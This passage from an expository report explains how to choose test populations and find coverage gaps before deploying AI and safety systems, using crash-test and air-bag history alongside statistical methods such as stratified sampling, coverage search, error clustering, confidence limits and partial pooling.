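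In the example, a tester who guesses that B's failure rate is 5 percent instead of 15 will draw 59 cases from B. This moderate mistake barely raises the overall standard error. A tester who expects B to do better than A, with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, will draw only nine cases, and the standard error will rise to 0.32 percentage points, worse than the 0.27 from proportional sampling. A tester with no information about B can assume a failure rate of 50 percent, at which results vary most. The tester will then draw 126 cases from B, and the standard error will be 0.24 points, almost as low as with perfect knowledge, so overestimating a small group's failure rate does little harm.

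Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from the model's training data, earlier audits or a small pilot. They caution that using a pilot to design the main study can bias the results unless the auditor pools the two properly. A small pilot can also miss failures by chance. Ten cases from B will include no failures about 20 percent of the time, and a tester who concluded that B's failure rate was zero would stop sampling B, the group that most needed it.

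*TS-Neyman* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns during testing how much each group's results vary. It uses Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible value from the evidence so far instead of using the current best estimate. A group with little evidence has a wide range of plausible values, so a few early successes are less likely to end its testing.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets the guess from a weaker model. That model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then selects a larger share of questions for grading in the groups with less agreement. On academic and visual benchmarks, this took 22.9 percent fewer graded answers on average than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

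The saving is useful, but the method sorts questions without accounting for who asks them. If the weaker model gives a distressed teenager the same bad advice ten times, the method classifies the question as easy. An auditor could first set a number of cases for each group of people, then use the method to choose questions within each group.

### Why one typical user is a poor reference

Developers sometimes try to avoid choosing among groups by testing with a typical user. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, showed how rarely such a person exists. Daniels, a US Air Force lieutenant, chose ten body measurements that mattered for clothing design from a 1950 survey of 4,063 airmen. He counted a man as roughly average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that usually covered the middle 25 to 30 percent of the men. For height, that meant about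 174 to 178 centimetres.

Daniels then removed everyone who was not average, one measurement at a time:

| Measurement added | Men still average on all so far |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
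| Crotch length | 0 |

Because body measurements are correlated, 73 men remained after the fourth step, instead of the about 22 who would have remained if the first four measurements had been independent. The correlation was still far too weak to leave anyone at the end. Daniels looked at 100 more measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40 percent of the population.

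The result undermines the assumption that a design suited to the average on every trait will suit most people, though it depends on using many measurements and a narrow definition of average. A mid-sized dummy may still be useful, since a person can differ from it in sleeve length and still move much like it in a crash. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's imagined user. If 80 percent of users share each of ten unrelated traits, such as being an adult, writing fluently and being in good health, only about 11 percent have all ten.

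Testing at the extremes instead of the average can also leave out more people than intended. Designers often cover the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, expecting to exclude 10 percent of people. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, applied those limits to 13 cockpit-related measurements of 1,547 naval aviators and excluded 52.6 percent. Even limits at the 3rd and 98th percentiles excluded 32.3 percent, when a designer might have expected 5. A test with one uniformly small body and one uniformly large body doesn't include someone with a tall torso and short arms. For a system that depends on several traits, testers therefore need unusual combinations of traits as well as the extremes of each.

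### Representative cases and the hardest ones

Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests use both a typical child, for automatic braking, and the pedestrian who is hardest to detect, for bonnets that pop up on impact. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) explains how to find the hardest-to-detect pedestrian for cars that sense contact with the bumper. The default is a standard impactor. A carmaker that considers it unsuitable must simulate the relevant bodies from a list of four: a six-year-old, a small woman, a mid-sized man and a large man. Each body must be simulated hitting the centre of the bumper and the edge of the sensing area, at the lowest speed at which the bonnet should rise. The simulations record quantities such as force, energy and how far the bumper bends, and identify the body size that is hardest for that sensor to detect.

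Which cases count as hard can depend on the technology. For a bumper sensor, the difficulty lies in how the leg loads the bumper, while for a camera it may be a child running out from behind a parked car. Ellway and colleagues call these two definitions of a hard case completely different. Cases that are hard for one AI model may likewise be easy for its successor, so testers should search again for each new system instead of reusing the old list.

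Even this worst-case test is partly based on typical cases. The simulated pedestrian is always walking across the car's path, because over 80 percent of pedestrian impacts in a German crash database involve someone crossing the road. This simplification is reasonable, but it leaves out people who are lying in the road or facing the car. The simulated bodies also don't include children under six.

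Testers need typical cases to estimate how often a system fails, and hard cases to find out where it fails. They should report the results separately, because adding hard cases to a representative sample would make the failure rate look too high.

### Causes of harm or demographic labels

The best way to describe the people at risk from air bags was by their distance from the bag. Transport Canada's *Air Bag Deactivation* explains that the force is greatest in the first 8 centimetres after the bag bursts through its cover. A properly restrained person sitting 25 centimetres from the cover touches the bag when it has almost finished inflating.

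Selecting test cases by distance from the steering wheel, rather than by sex or height, covers both a short woman who sits close to reach the pedals and a tall man who has fainted over the wheel. It also suggests a repair, such as a sensor that detects when someone is too close, and requires no personal information about the driver. A test defined as "small women" would include many who sit at a safe distance and miss everyone else who sits too close.

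But testers can select by cause only once they know the cause. Researchers still can't fully explain why women break their ankles more often than men in similar crashes, and they wouldn't know about the difference without comparing the sexes. Similarly, comparing Black and White patients exposed the health algorithm's mistake of predicting costs instead of illness, which an auditor with a list of technical causes might not have thought to check.

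Labels such as age and sex are also more practical because crash records include them but seldom include how far someone sat from the wheel. US rules on switching off air bags use both labels and circumstances. NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) describes the groups at risk partly by circumstance, such as people who "cannot avoid sitting extremely close to air bags", and partly by medical condition. NHTSA's current criteria include a child under 13 who has to ride in front for medical monitoring. Age is an imperfect sign of risk, but a parent or official can check it far more easily than a child's position in a moving car.

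It is better to build test cases around suspected causes and then compare results by demographic group. If short women and tall men have the same injury risk at the same distance from an air bag, distance probably explains why their overall injury rates differ. If a gap remains, either the testers have missed a cause or the stand-ins for one group don't represent it well. Testers should also report how many people in each group are exposed to the cause. Otherwise, a design that endangers everyone within 10 centimetres of the wheel could seem to affect men and women equally, even if most of the people sitting that close are women.

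### People who never use the system

Bystanders are easy to leave out because they don't buy the product, hold an account or send the developer complaints. A man whom police wrongly arrest after a face recognition match has never used the software. A developer that samples test cases from its own users will give people like him no weight, however carefully it balances the sample.

Regulators have begun to include bystanders in car ratings. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopts tests that strike the front of a car with models of adult and child heads and upper and lower legs. Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme awards 20 of its 100 crash-protection points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists in an impact.

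An evaluation that includes bystanders must also choose which bystanders to use as its reference. Transport & Environment's *Ever higher bonnets* (2025), a report by a campaign group, proposes limiting the bonnets of new cars to a height of 85 centimetres, which is intended to protect 95 percent of adult women involved in pedestrian crashes. Women are a better reference than men because they are shorter on average, but a bonnet of that height would still hit a one-metre child in the upper body. The report also finds that a driver of average height in a Land Rover Defender can't see children aged up to four and a half standing directly in front. A limit based on adults therefore leaves out young children, even though the report's own evidence shows that they are in danger.

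The interests of users and bystanders can conflict. Euro NCAP's 50 km/h frontal test uses a trolley to represent the other car. Ellway and colleagues explain that a heavier trolley requires more protection for the people in the tested car, while limiting its weight allows further progress in protecting the people in the other car. The trolley's weight therefore affects how engineers balance the safety of the two groups.

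### Who decides which groups count

Combining even a few traits produces more groups than most budgets allow, so evaluators have to leave some out or merge them. NIST's five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes make 50 groups, so a test of 1,000 cases would have 20 for each. Singh and colleagues list auditing many overlapping groups as a problem for future work.

Developers know most about how their system works, but they also benefit if the groups tested are ones on which it does well. Public consultation can partly correct for this. NHTSA received more than 2,800 comments on its pedestrian proposal, which broadly supported the focus on pedestrians, but many did not directly answer the agency's questions. Such comments seem more useful for identifying who is missing from a test than for deciding how many test cases each group needs. They also favour people who have organisations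 to speak for them, and a 14-year-old chatbot user or a future victim of mistaken identity usually has none.

Euro NCAP's rule for the hardest-to-detect pedestrian is a promising model. An outside body sets the default, and a company may depart from it if it can show with evidence that another choice is better. For AI, a regulator or independent evaluator could publish a minimum list of groups for each kind of product. The developer would have to add any group that its own records showed to be at risk, and publicly justify any omission.

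The burden of proof matters just as much. Singh and colleagues set up their main test for outside auditors, who start by assuming that the system is fair and look for evidence against it. With a small sample, such an audit will often miss unfairness. The researchers suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the assumption, so that the developer has to show the gap is within a tolerable limit. The reversed test is more appropriate for a release decision, because a lack of data then counts against release.

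### Could equal risk make everyone less safe?

Reporting gaps between groups may encourage developers to close them by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. In the two-group example, a developer could eliminate the gap by raising A's failure rate to match B's 15 percent. Failures among 100,000 people would then rise from 790 to 15,000.

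Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many common fairness methods narrow the gap between groups partly by making the system worse for the better-served group, because these methods measure only the difference between groups. They propose setting a minimum standard of performance for every group instead. If the maximum failure rate were 5 percent, a developer whose system exceeded it for one group would have to improve the system for that group and would gain nothing by making it worse for another.

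A minimum standard doesn't resolve conflicts in which helping one group unavoidably harms another. Suppose a change lowers B's failure rate from 15 to 5 percent but raises A's slightly. It prevents 200 failures in B per 100,000 people, so total failures fall as long as A's rate stays below about 0.7 percent. Above that, the change protects B but increases total failures, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to make it.

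Air bags posed this kind of conflict, because making them all gentler might have helped the people sitting closest but protected others less. A sensor that adjusts the bag to the occupant could help both groups, so an apparent conflict is a reason to look for a better design before accepting a tradeoff.

The risk of levelling down is a good reason to be careful about the rule for release, but a developer should still include B in the test. Without knowing B's failure rate, the developer can't tell whether a change would help B, harm A or do both.

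### A written procedure

A developer should write down its choice of reference population before running the test, so that it can't redefine the groups after seeing the results. An auditor can then check each of these steps:

1. **State the claim.** Say exactly what the test should establish, for example that the system fails fewer than 1 percent of people overall and no more than 5 percent of any listed group.
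2. **List everyone the system could harm.** Include bystanders and people who use it through another company's product. For each hazard, record who meets it, how often, and where that information comes from.
3. **List suspected causes and known disparities.** Use injury records, complaints, earlier audits and the experience of affected people. Keep a demographic group on the list if its results are worse, even when nobody knows why.
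4. **Choose a sampling rule for each claim.** Name the question it answers and explain why another rule would be less suitable. If one sample has to support both an overall rate and a rate for each group, show the expected error of both.
5. **Write down the guesses.** Give the assumed failure rate for every group and its source, and use a pessimistic figure where there is none. Set a minimum number of cases per group, and say how results from a pilot may change the split.
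6. **Add hard cases separately.** Search for the people and situations that this version of the system handles worst, including unusual combinations of traits. Keep them out of the estimate of the overall failure rate.
7. **Name the people the test leaves out.** Give the reason for each omission, such as cost, privacy or the lack of a good stand-in, and limit the safety claim to the people the test covers.
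8. **Fix the consequences.** Decide which group results would block release, who may grant an exception, and what change in the system or its users would require a new reference population.

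## How can gaps in coverage be found before deployment?

An auditor can look for gaps in six steps, starting with a count of test cases. The later steps need more data and more judgement, but they can find people whom a count misses.

| Step | Input | Calculation | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count cases | Test records and a list of groups and situations | Cases in each combination | Empty and thin cells | The list omits someone |
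| 2. Compare shares | The counts and an estimate of who meets the hazard | Share of the test divided by share of the population at risk | A ratio for each group | The estimate is biased |
| 3. Search combinations | Every attribute recorded for each case | Cases matching each combination | The broadest combinations with too few cases | Nobody recorded the attribute that matters |
| 4. Cluster errors | Cases with the system's answers and the correct ones | Failure rates among similar cases | Clusters with many failures | The people affected are not in the test |
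| 5. Compare with a pilot | Test data and data from limited real use | A classifier that tells the two apart | Pilot cases unlike the test | Pilot users differ from later users |
| 6. Calculate uncertainty | Cases and failures for each group | Confidence limits and power | The failure rates the test can rule out | The cases are not independent |

A hypothetical delivery robot drives on pavements and has to stop for people. Its developer has recorded 2,000 test encounters and wants to claim that the robot fails to stop in time in fewer than 1 percent of encounters overall, and in no more than 5 percent of encounters with any listed group.

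### Counting cases by group and situation

| Test encounters | Daylight, in full view | Dark | Partly hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 1,100 | 400 | 200 | 1,700 |
| Children under 10 | 120 | 10 | 20 | 150 |
| People with a cane or walker | 90 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Wheelchair users | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,340 | 430 | 230 | 2,000 |

A report that gave only the totals would accurately list 30 encounters with wheelchair users and 430 encounters in the dark, but only the full table shows that no encounter with a wheelchair user happened in the dark. Some empty cells are harmless because the combination can't occur, so the auditor should mark each empty cell as impossible or untested.

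The choice of rows matters as much as the counts. A row for "children under 10" combines toddlers with nine-year-olds, although toddlers are much easier to miss behind a parked car. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to drop groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other". A merged row can have plenty of cases and still not show how well the system works for any of the groups in it.

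### Comparing shares with the population at risk

Medical researchers compare a trial's participants with the patients who have the disease by using the participation-to-prevalence ratio:

$$\text{PPR} = \frac{\text{group's share of trial participants}}{\text{group's share of people with the disease}}$$

*An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, a review of eye-surgery trials, compares each group's share of trial participants with its share of people who have the disease. It counts a group as under-represented if the ratio of the first to the second is below 0.8, and over-represented if it is above 1.2. The review estimates that Black patients make up 22.9 percent of Americans with the most common form of glaucoma, so a trial in which 10 percent of participants were Black would have a ratio of 0.44 for that group.

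For the robot, the right denominator is a group's share of encounters, which the developer can estimate by counting people on the streets where the robot will drive. If adults on foot make up 81 percent of encounters, children 12.5 percent, people with a cane or walker 5 percent and wheelchair users 1.5 percent, the ratios are 1.05, 0.60, 1.20 and 1.00. Children are clearly under-represented, and wheelchair users have two empty cells despite their ratio of 1.00.

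The ratio also doesn't reflect how many cases there are. A test with one wheelchair user among 67 people would score 1.00 too, so treating 0.8 as a pass mark would be a mistake.

The population figures used to judge coverage can also be wrong. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* found that women's enrolment matched or exceeded their share of patients in 67 percent of the trials it examined, but it warns that those shares depend on who gets a diagnosis. If doctors learned to recognise a disease from its symptoms in men, they will miss some women who have it, and a trial with too few women will look proportionate.

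### Searching every combination of attributes

When records have many attributes, nobody can inspect every combination by eye. Thirteen yes-or-no attributes, each of which can also be left unspecified, give about 1.6 million combinations. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes algorithms that search these combinations for gaps.

A pattern is a combination of attributes, such as "female, any age, Hispanic, widowed". Its coverage is the number of records that match it, and it is uncovered if that number is below a threshold. A suggested rule of thumb is a threshold of around 30. If the data has too few widowed Hispanic people, it must also have too few widowed Hispanic women, so listing the narrower pattern adds nothing. The algorithms therefore report only *maximal uncovered patterns*, which are uncovered patterns whose broader versions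 are all covered. The same logic lets the algorithms skip large parts of the search.

Asudeh and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people used to study predictions of reoffending. They checked coverage by sex, age group, race and marital status, with a low threshold of 10 records. Each value of each attribute met the threshold on its own, but they still found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. For example, the dataset included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times.

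The researchers also trained a model on the data without any Hispanic women and tested it on 20 of them. It was right less than half the time for these women, compared with 76 percent overall. Their accuracy rose as the researchers added Hispanic women to the training data, while overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent. With only 20 people, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

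Every row and column total in the robot's table reaches 30, but six of the twelve cells do not. Longer lists of gaps need sorting. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, fewer than 40 of which involved only two attributes. Patterns with fewer attributes usually deserve attention first because they describe more people. An expert also has to remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant.

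Filling the gaps can take less data than the length of the list would imply, since one new case may match several patterns. For COMPAS, with some unrealistic combinations excluded, the algorithm proposed adding only five kinds of people to cover every pair of attributes. No algorithm can guarantee a fast search in the worst case, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially. The search also uses only recorded attributes, which is a more serious limit for an audit. If nobody recorded who used a wheelchair, the search will report no gap for wheelchair users.

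### Finding clusters of errors without group labels

*Slice discovery* looks for groups by starting with the system's mistakes. One widely used method, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), first uses an existing model to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. It then clusters images whose embeddings, correct answers and answers from the system under test are all similar, so that a cluster tends to contain one kind of mistake. Because the embedding model also handles text, Domino can label each cluster with the phrase whose embedding is closest.

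To find out how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which they knew where a model was weak. Domino found the weakness in 36 percent of the settings, while earlier methods found it in no more than 23 percent. Domino also produced the exact name of the group in 35 percent of the settings.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on four image datasets with known failures. Each score is the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the known failure. On ordinary neural networks, Domino averaged between 44 and 75 percent, depending on the dataset, while a method called Spotlight averaged between 0 and 25 percent. These scores are generous because each uses the cluster that best matches the known failure, and an auditor who doesn't know the failure can't pick out that cluster.

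Konforti and colleagues' method scored 78 to 100 percent. It works only on networks that first predict traits people have labelled, such as "blonde hair", and the researchers note that it may do worse when those labels are incomplete, so it is least suited to finding a trait that nobody thought to label. They also found that older methods gave some wrong explanations, such as Domino's description of one cluster of misclassified women as "man".

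Scoring a method on real failures is harder because nobody has a full list of them. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard evaluation, and *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that researchers mainly measure how pure the clusters are. Purity does not measure how many failures a method missed.

The best evidence from real data comes from medical images. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied a simplified Domino to a model that classifies skin lesions in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). In one cluster of 738 lesions, the model was only 5 percent accurate. The clusters did not correspond to patients' sex, so an audit by sex would not have found this failure.

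*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across 15 discovered clusters, compared with 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and type of image. In a cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model was 89 percent accurate but detected only about 10 percent of enlarged hearts.

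Part of the wider range comes from the method. It forms clusters using the model's own predictions, so it tends to group confident positive predictions together, including false alarms. The cluster with 61 percent accuracy was one of these, and its distinguishing feature was "positive predictions", which describes the model's behaviour and not a kind of patient. Several other clusters had no clear description. Two clusters mostly showed tubes or other medical devices, yet the share of enlarged hearts the model detected differed between them by 24 percentage points, for reasons nobody could identify from the records.

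People can also misread a cluster that looks clear. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different users drew different conclusions from the same cluster, and that even when a description fit most of the images in a cluster, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images fitting that description. Auditors should therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis until they have tested the system on new cases that fit the description.

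Some failures are unlikely to form a cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore incidental variation, such as small differences in how a machine took an image. If that variation causes the errors, the embedding may barely reflect it. Clustering also cannot find people who have no cases in the test data.

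### Telling test data from pilot data

A pilot, in which a few people use the system under supervision, can reveal people and situations missing from the test. The auditor mixes test cases with pilot cases and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The auditor then measures how well it does so with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random pilot case a higher "pilot" score than a random test case. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), an AUC near 0.5 suggests no difference between the two sets, and a high AUC means they are easy to separate.

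Finding a gap takes more data when the difference is harder to see. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated changes in the patients whose eyes a diagnostic system examined. With 500 training images, their classifier always detected a change in image quality or in the presence of other illnesses. Even with 30,000 images, it detected a change in the patients' sex, which a person can't see in a picture of the retina, only 79 percent of the time. A pilot of a few hundred people could miss such a change.

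Text usually gives the classifier more features to use, sometimes including superficial ones such as length. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) compares 300 verified questions for web-browsing agents with 100 synthetic ones. A classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.89, but question length alone gave an AUC of 0.79. An auditor who saw only the first figure might conclude that the two sets differed greatly in content, when much of the difference was in length.

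Even simple differences between test questions and real ones can change a test score, however. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic questions for a document-search system with questions from real users, who wrote short phrases and mostly asked about a few administrative tasks. A score on one set was a poor guide to the score on the other. A trivial program that always returned the five most requested pages found the right page for 54.5 percent of the real questions and 23.3 percent of the synthetic ones.

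A detectable difference may be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray models without changing their outputs. A monitor of those representations raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

The classifier is most useful for choosing which cases to examine. The auditor can take the hundred pilot cases it scores as least like the test cases, have people describe them, and check how the system handled each one. In the robot's pilot, these might be children on kick scooters, a group nobody had listed. But a pilot run only near a university may include few children. Data collected after release can fill in some of what a pilot misses, but only after those people have been exposed to the system.

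### What a clean result can rule out

After finding the gaps, the auditor has to work out how much the remaining cases prove. If a system fails with probability $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit:

$$r_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With any higher failure rate, there would have been a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The last column below applies to a group that makes up 2 percent of people, like group B in the earlier examples.

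| Cases with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Random cases needed to include that many from B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 percent | 1,000 |
| 59 | 5 percent | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1 percent | about 15,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent | about 150,000 |

A proportional test of 1,000 people could therefore include 20 members of B. Even if the test recorded no failures among them, the failure rate for B could still be nearly 14 percent.

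A case counts towards $n$ only if it could have produced the failure. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes this point about medical tests, where only people with the disease can reveal missed diagnoses. Bissoto and colleagues' cluster of 738 skin lesions contained 17 malignant ones. Even if the model had detected all 17, it could still miss up to 16 percent of cancers of that kind.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose three volunteers supplied the robot's 30 wheelchair encounters, ten each. If $m$ cases come from each person and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth roughly

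$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 encounters are worth about five and a half, and the upper limit rises from 9.5 to about 42 percent. Ten more recordings of the same three people would barely help, while ten new people would.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. A perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, but it provides little evidence about rarer harms. A perfect score is 0.77 times as likely if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, so it hardly helps to tell the two rates apart.

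Developers may be able to estimate rare failures without millions of test cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful reply, even when that probability is tiny. They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is an advance for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the forecast extrapolates from the kinds of query in the test, so it can't make up for a group whose queries are missing.

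### Detecting a difference between groups

Showing that a system treats one group worse usually takes more data than showing that it fails. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and 80 percent is a common target. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the smallest difference the test can detect with that power is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A} + \frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}} .$$

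If the robot fails in 0.5 percent of encounters with adults, and the test includes 1,700 adults and 150 children, $d$ is about 5.4 percentage points. The robot would have to fail with children almost 12 times as often as with adults for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 2 percent failure rate with children, four times the rate with adults, would take about 760 children.

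*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) demonstrates the effect with simulated data. A gap of 15 percentage points built into the data was statistically significant in about 9 percent of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95 percent when it had 120. In very small groups, significance can be impossible. If a system rejects half of all applicants, four rejections out of four would happen by chance 6 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff.

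Combining attributes divides the data into smaller groups, which can leave too few people in each to test reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) analysed a clinical dataset in which 75 percent of the groups defined by one attribute had adequate statistical power, compared with 31.3 percent of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three.

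"No significant difference" is a poor summary of an audit's result for a small group. Roy and colleagues list three explanations for this result, which the result alone cannot distinguish: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) audits software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve treatment. It sensibly concludes that there is no meaningful disparity only if statistical power was at least 80 percent, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive.

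The opposite error, a false alarm, becomes likely when an auditor tests many groups, as in the earlier example of 20 groups with identical failure rates. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Roy and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the differences with the $k$ smallest p-values.

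Correcting for multiple comparisons is appropriate when the auditor wants to name the groups that a system treats worse. It is unnecessary when a release rule requires the upper confidence limit on every group's failure rate to fall below 5 percent. If the system's true failure rate for some group is above 5 percent, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that group's test, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. A correction that demands stronger evidence of harm would make small groups even harder to protect.

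### Why reweighting can't fill an empty cell

Reweighting can correct a test's mix of cases afterwards, but only where there are cases to weight. In the robot's test, 80 percent of the encounters with children took place in daylight and full view. Suppose the street count puts that share at 60 percent, with 15 percent in the dark and 25 percent involving a child who is partly hidden. The robot failed in none of the 120 daylight encounters, 1 of the 10 in the dark and 2 of the 20 with a hidden child. The raw failure rate is 3 in 150, or 2 percent. Reweighted, it is

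$$0.60 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4 \text{ percent}.$$

The price is precision, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

This gives 119 cases for the children instead of 150, and even 119 is too high. The formula assumes that results vary equally in every cell, but here all the failures are in the thinly tested ones. The reweighted rate therefore has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary sample of 119.

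Reweighting can't make up for a test that includes no wheelchair users in the dark, because the weight is the cell's real share of encounters divided by its share of the test, and its share of the test is zero. Suppose 30 percent of encounters with wheelchair users happen in the dark or when they are partly hidden, and the test includes none of these. Even if the robot never fails in the other 70 percent, its failure rate for wheelchair users as a whole could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent. Software that drops the empty cells without warning and rescales the rest treats the failure rate in the untested conditions as equal to the rate in the tested ones.

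### Borrowing evidence from other groups

*Partial pooling* is a more careful way to handle thin cells. It moves each group's measured failure rate towards the average for all groups, and moves small groups furthest:

$$\hat r_g = \lambda_g\, r_g^{\text{measured}} + (1-\lambda_g)\,\bar r , \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2/n_g}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average rate, $\tau$ is how much true rates typically vary between groups, and $s_g^2/n_g$ is the squared standard error of group $g$'s result. The method assumes the auditor has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular group to be unusual.

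Pooling information across subgroups often works well. *A structured regression approach* reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical clinical trials that pooling can predict results better than estimating each subgroup separately.

The assumption is dangerous for the groups an audit of representation is meant to protect. Suppose the robot's developer tests group B, whose true failure rate is 15 percent, and finds 3 failures in 20 cases. If the average is 0.79 percent and the developer assumes that groups typically differ by 2 percentage points, $\lambda$ is 0.06 and the pooled estimate is 1.6 percent. The measured rate was correct, but pooling reduced it to about a ninth of the true rate. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026),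 a study of estimates from educational tests, also found larger errors when a very small group differed from the source it borrowed from.

Researchers often judge pooling methods by their average error over all groups, as *SureMap* (2024) does. A method can do well by that measure while badly underestimating the risk to one group. An auditor should therefore publish each group's measured rate and its limits beside any pooled estimate. If a group has no test data, the pooled estimate is only a prediction from other groups' results and shouldn't count as a test.

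### When nobody recorded who was in the test

All of these checks require knowing which group each case belongs to, and that information is often missing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices cleared for sale in the United States, in which fewer than 4 percent provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19 percent reported on age groups. Collecting such data can be expensive or intrusive, and in some places the law restricts it.

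Some auditors guess a person's group from a name, an address or a photograph. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that this shrinks the measured disparity even when most guesses are right. The reason is easy to see with group B, which is 2 percent of people. Suppose a guessing method recognises 90 percent of B's members and wrongly assigns 5 percent of A's members to B. It is right about 95 percent of people. But A is so much larger that only 27 percent of those it labels "B" really belong there. Their failure rate is

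$$0.27 \times 15 + 0.73 \times 0.5 \approx 4.4 \text{ percent},$$

so a group with a failure rate of 15 percent appears to pass a 5 percent limit. This calculation assumes that the wrong guesses have nothing to do with the failures. If they are related, for example because both depend on the neighbourhood, the audit can also report a disparity that does not exist.

An evaluation needs demographic labels for its test cases, not for everyone who will use the product, so it is usually better to collect them from a smaller group of volunteers. The volunteers can consent to providing the labels, and an outside auditor can keep the labels from the developer. Sometimes a label closer to the cause of a disparity can replace a demographic one. For example, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes using skin type to label images.

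If some demographic labels are still missing, the people without them may differ from those with them. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines labels missing at random and labels whose absence depends on the person. A simple check is to compare failure rates for people with and without labels. If the system fails unlabelled people much more often, the results for labelled people are probably too favourable.

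### Groups nobody thought to list

Error clusters and pilot data can reveal a group that nobody had listed, but only if at least a few of its members are present in the data. For people absent from both, the auditor needs other evidence, such as complaints, injury records and the system's design, which can suggest new rows for the table. For example, an engineer who knows that the robot's camera sits 40 centimetres above the ground can ask how the robot would classify someone lying on the pavement, without waiting for a case to occur.

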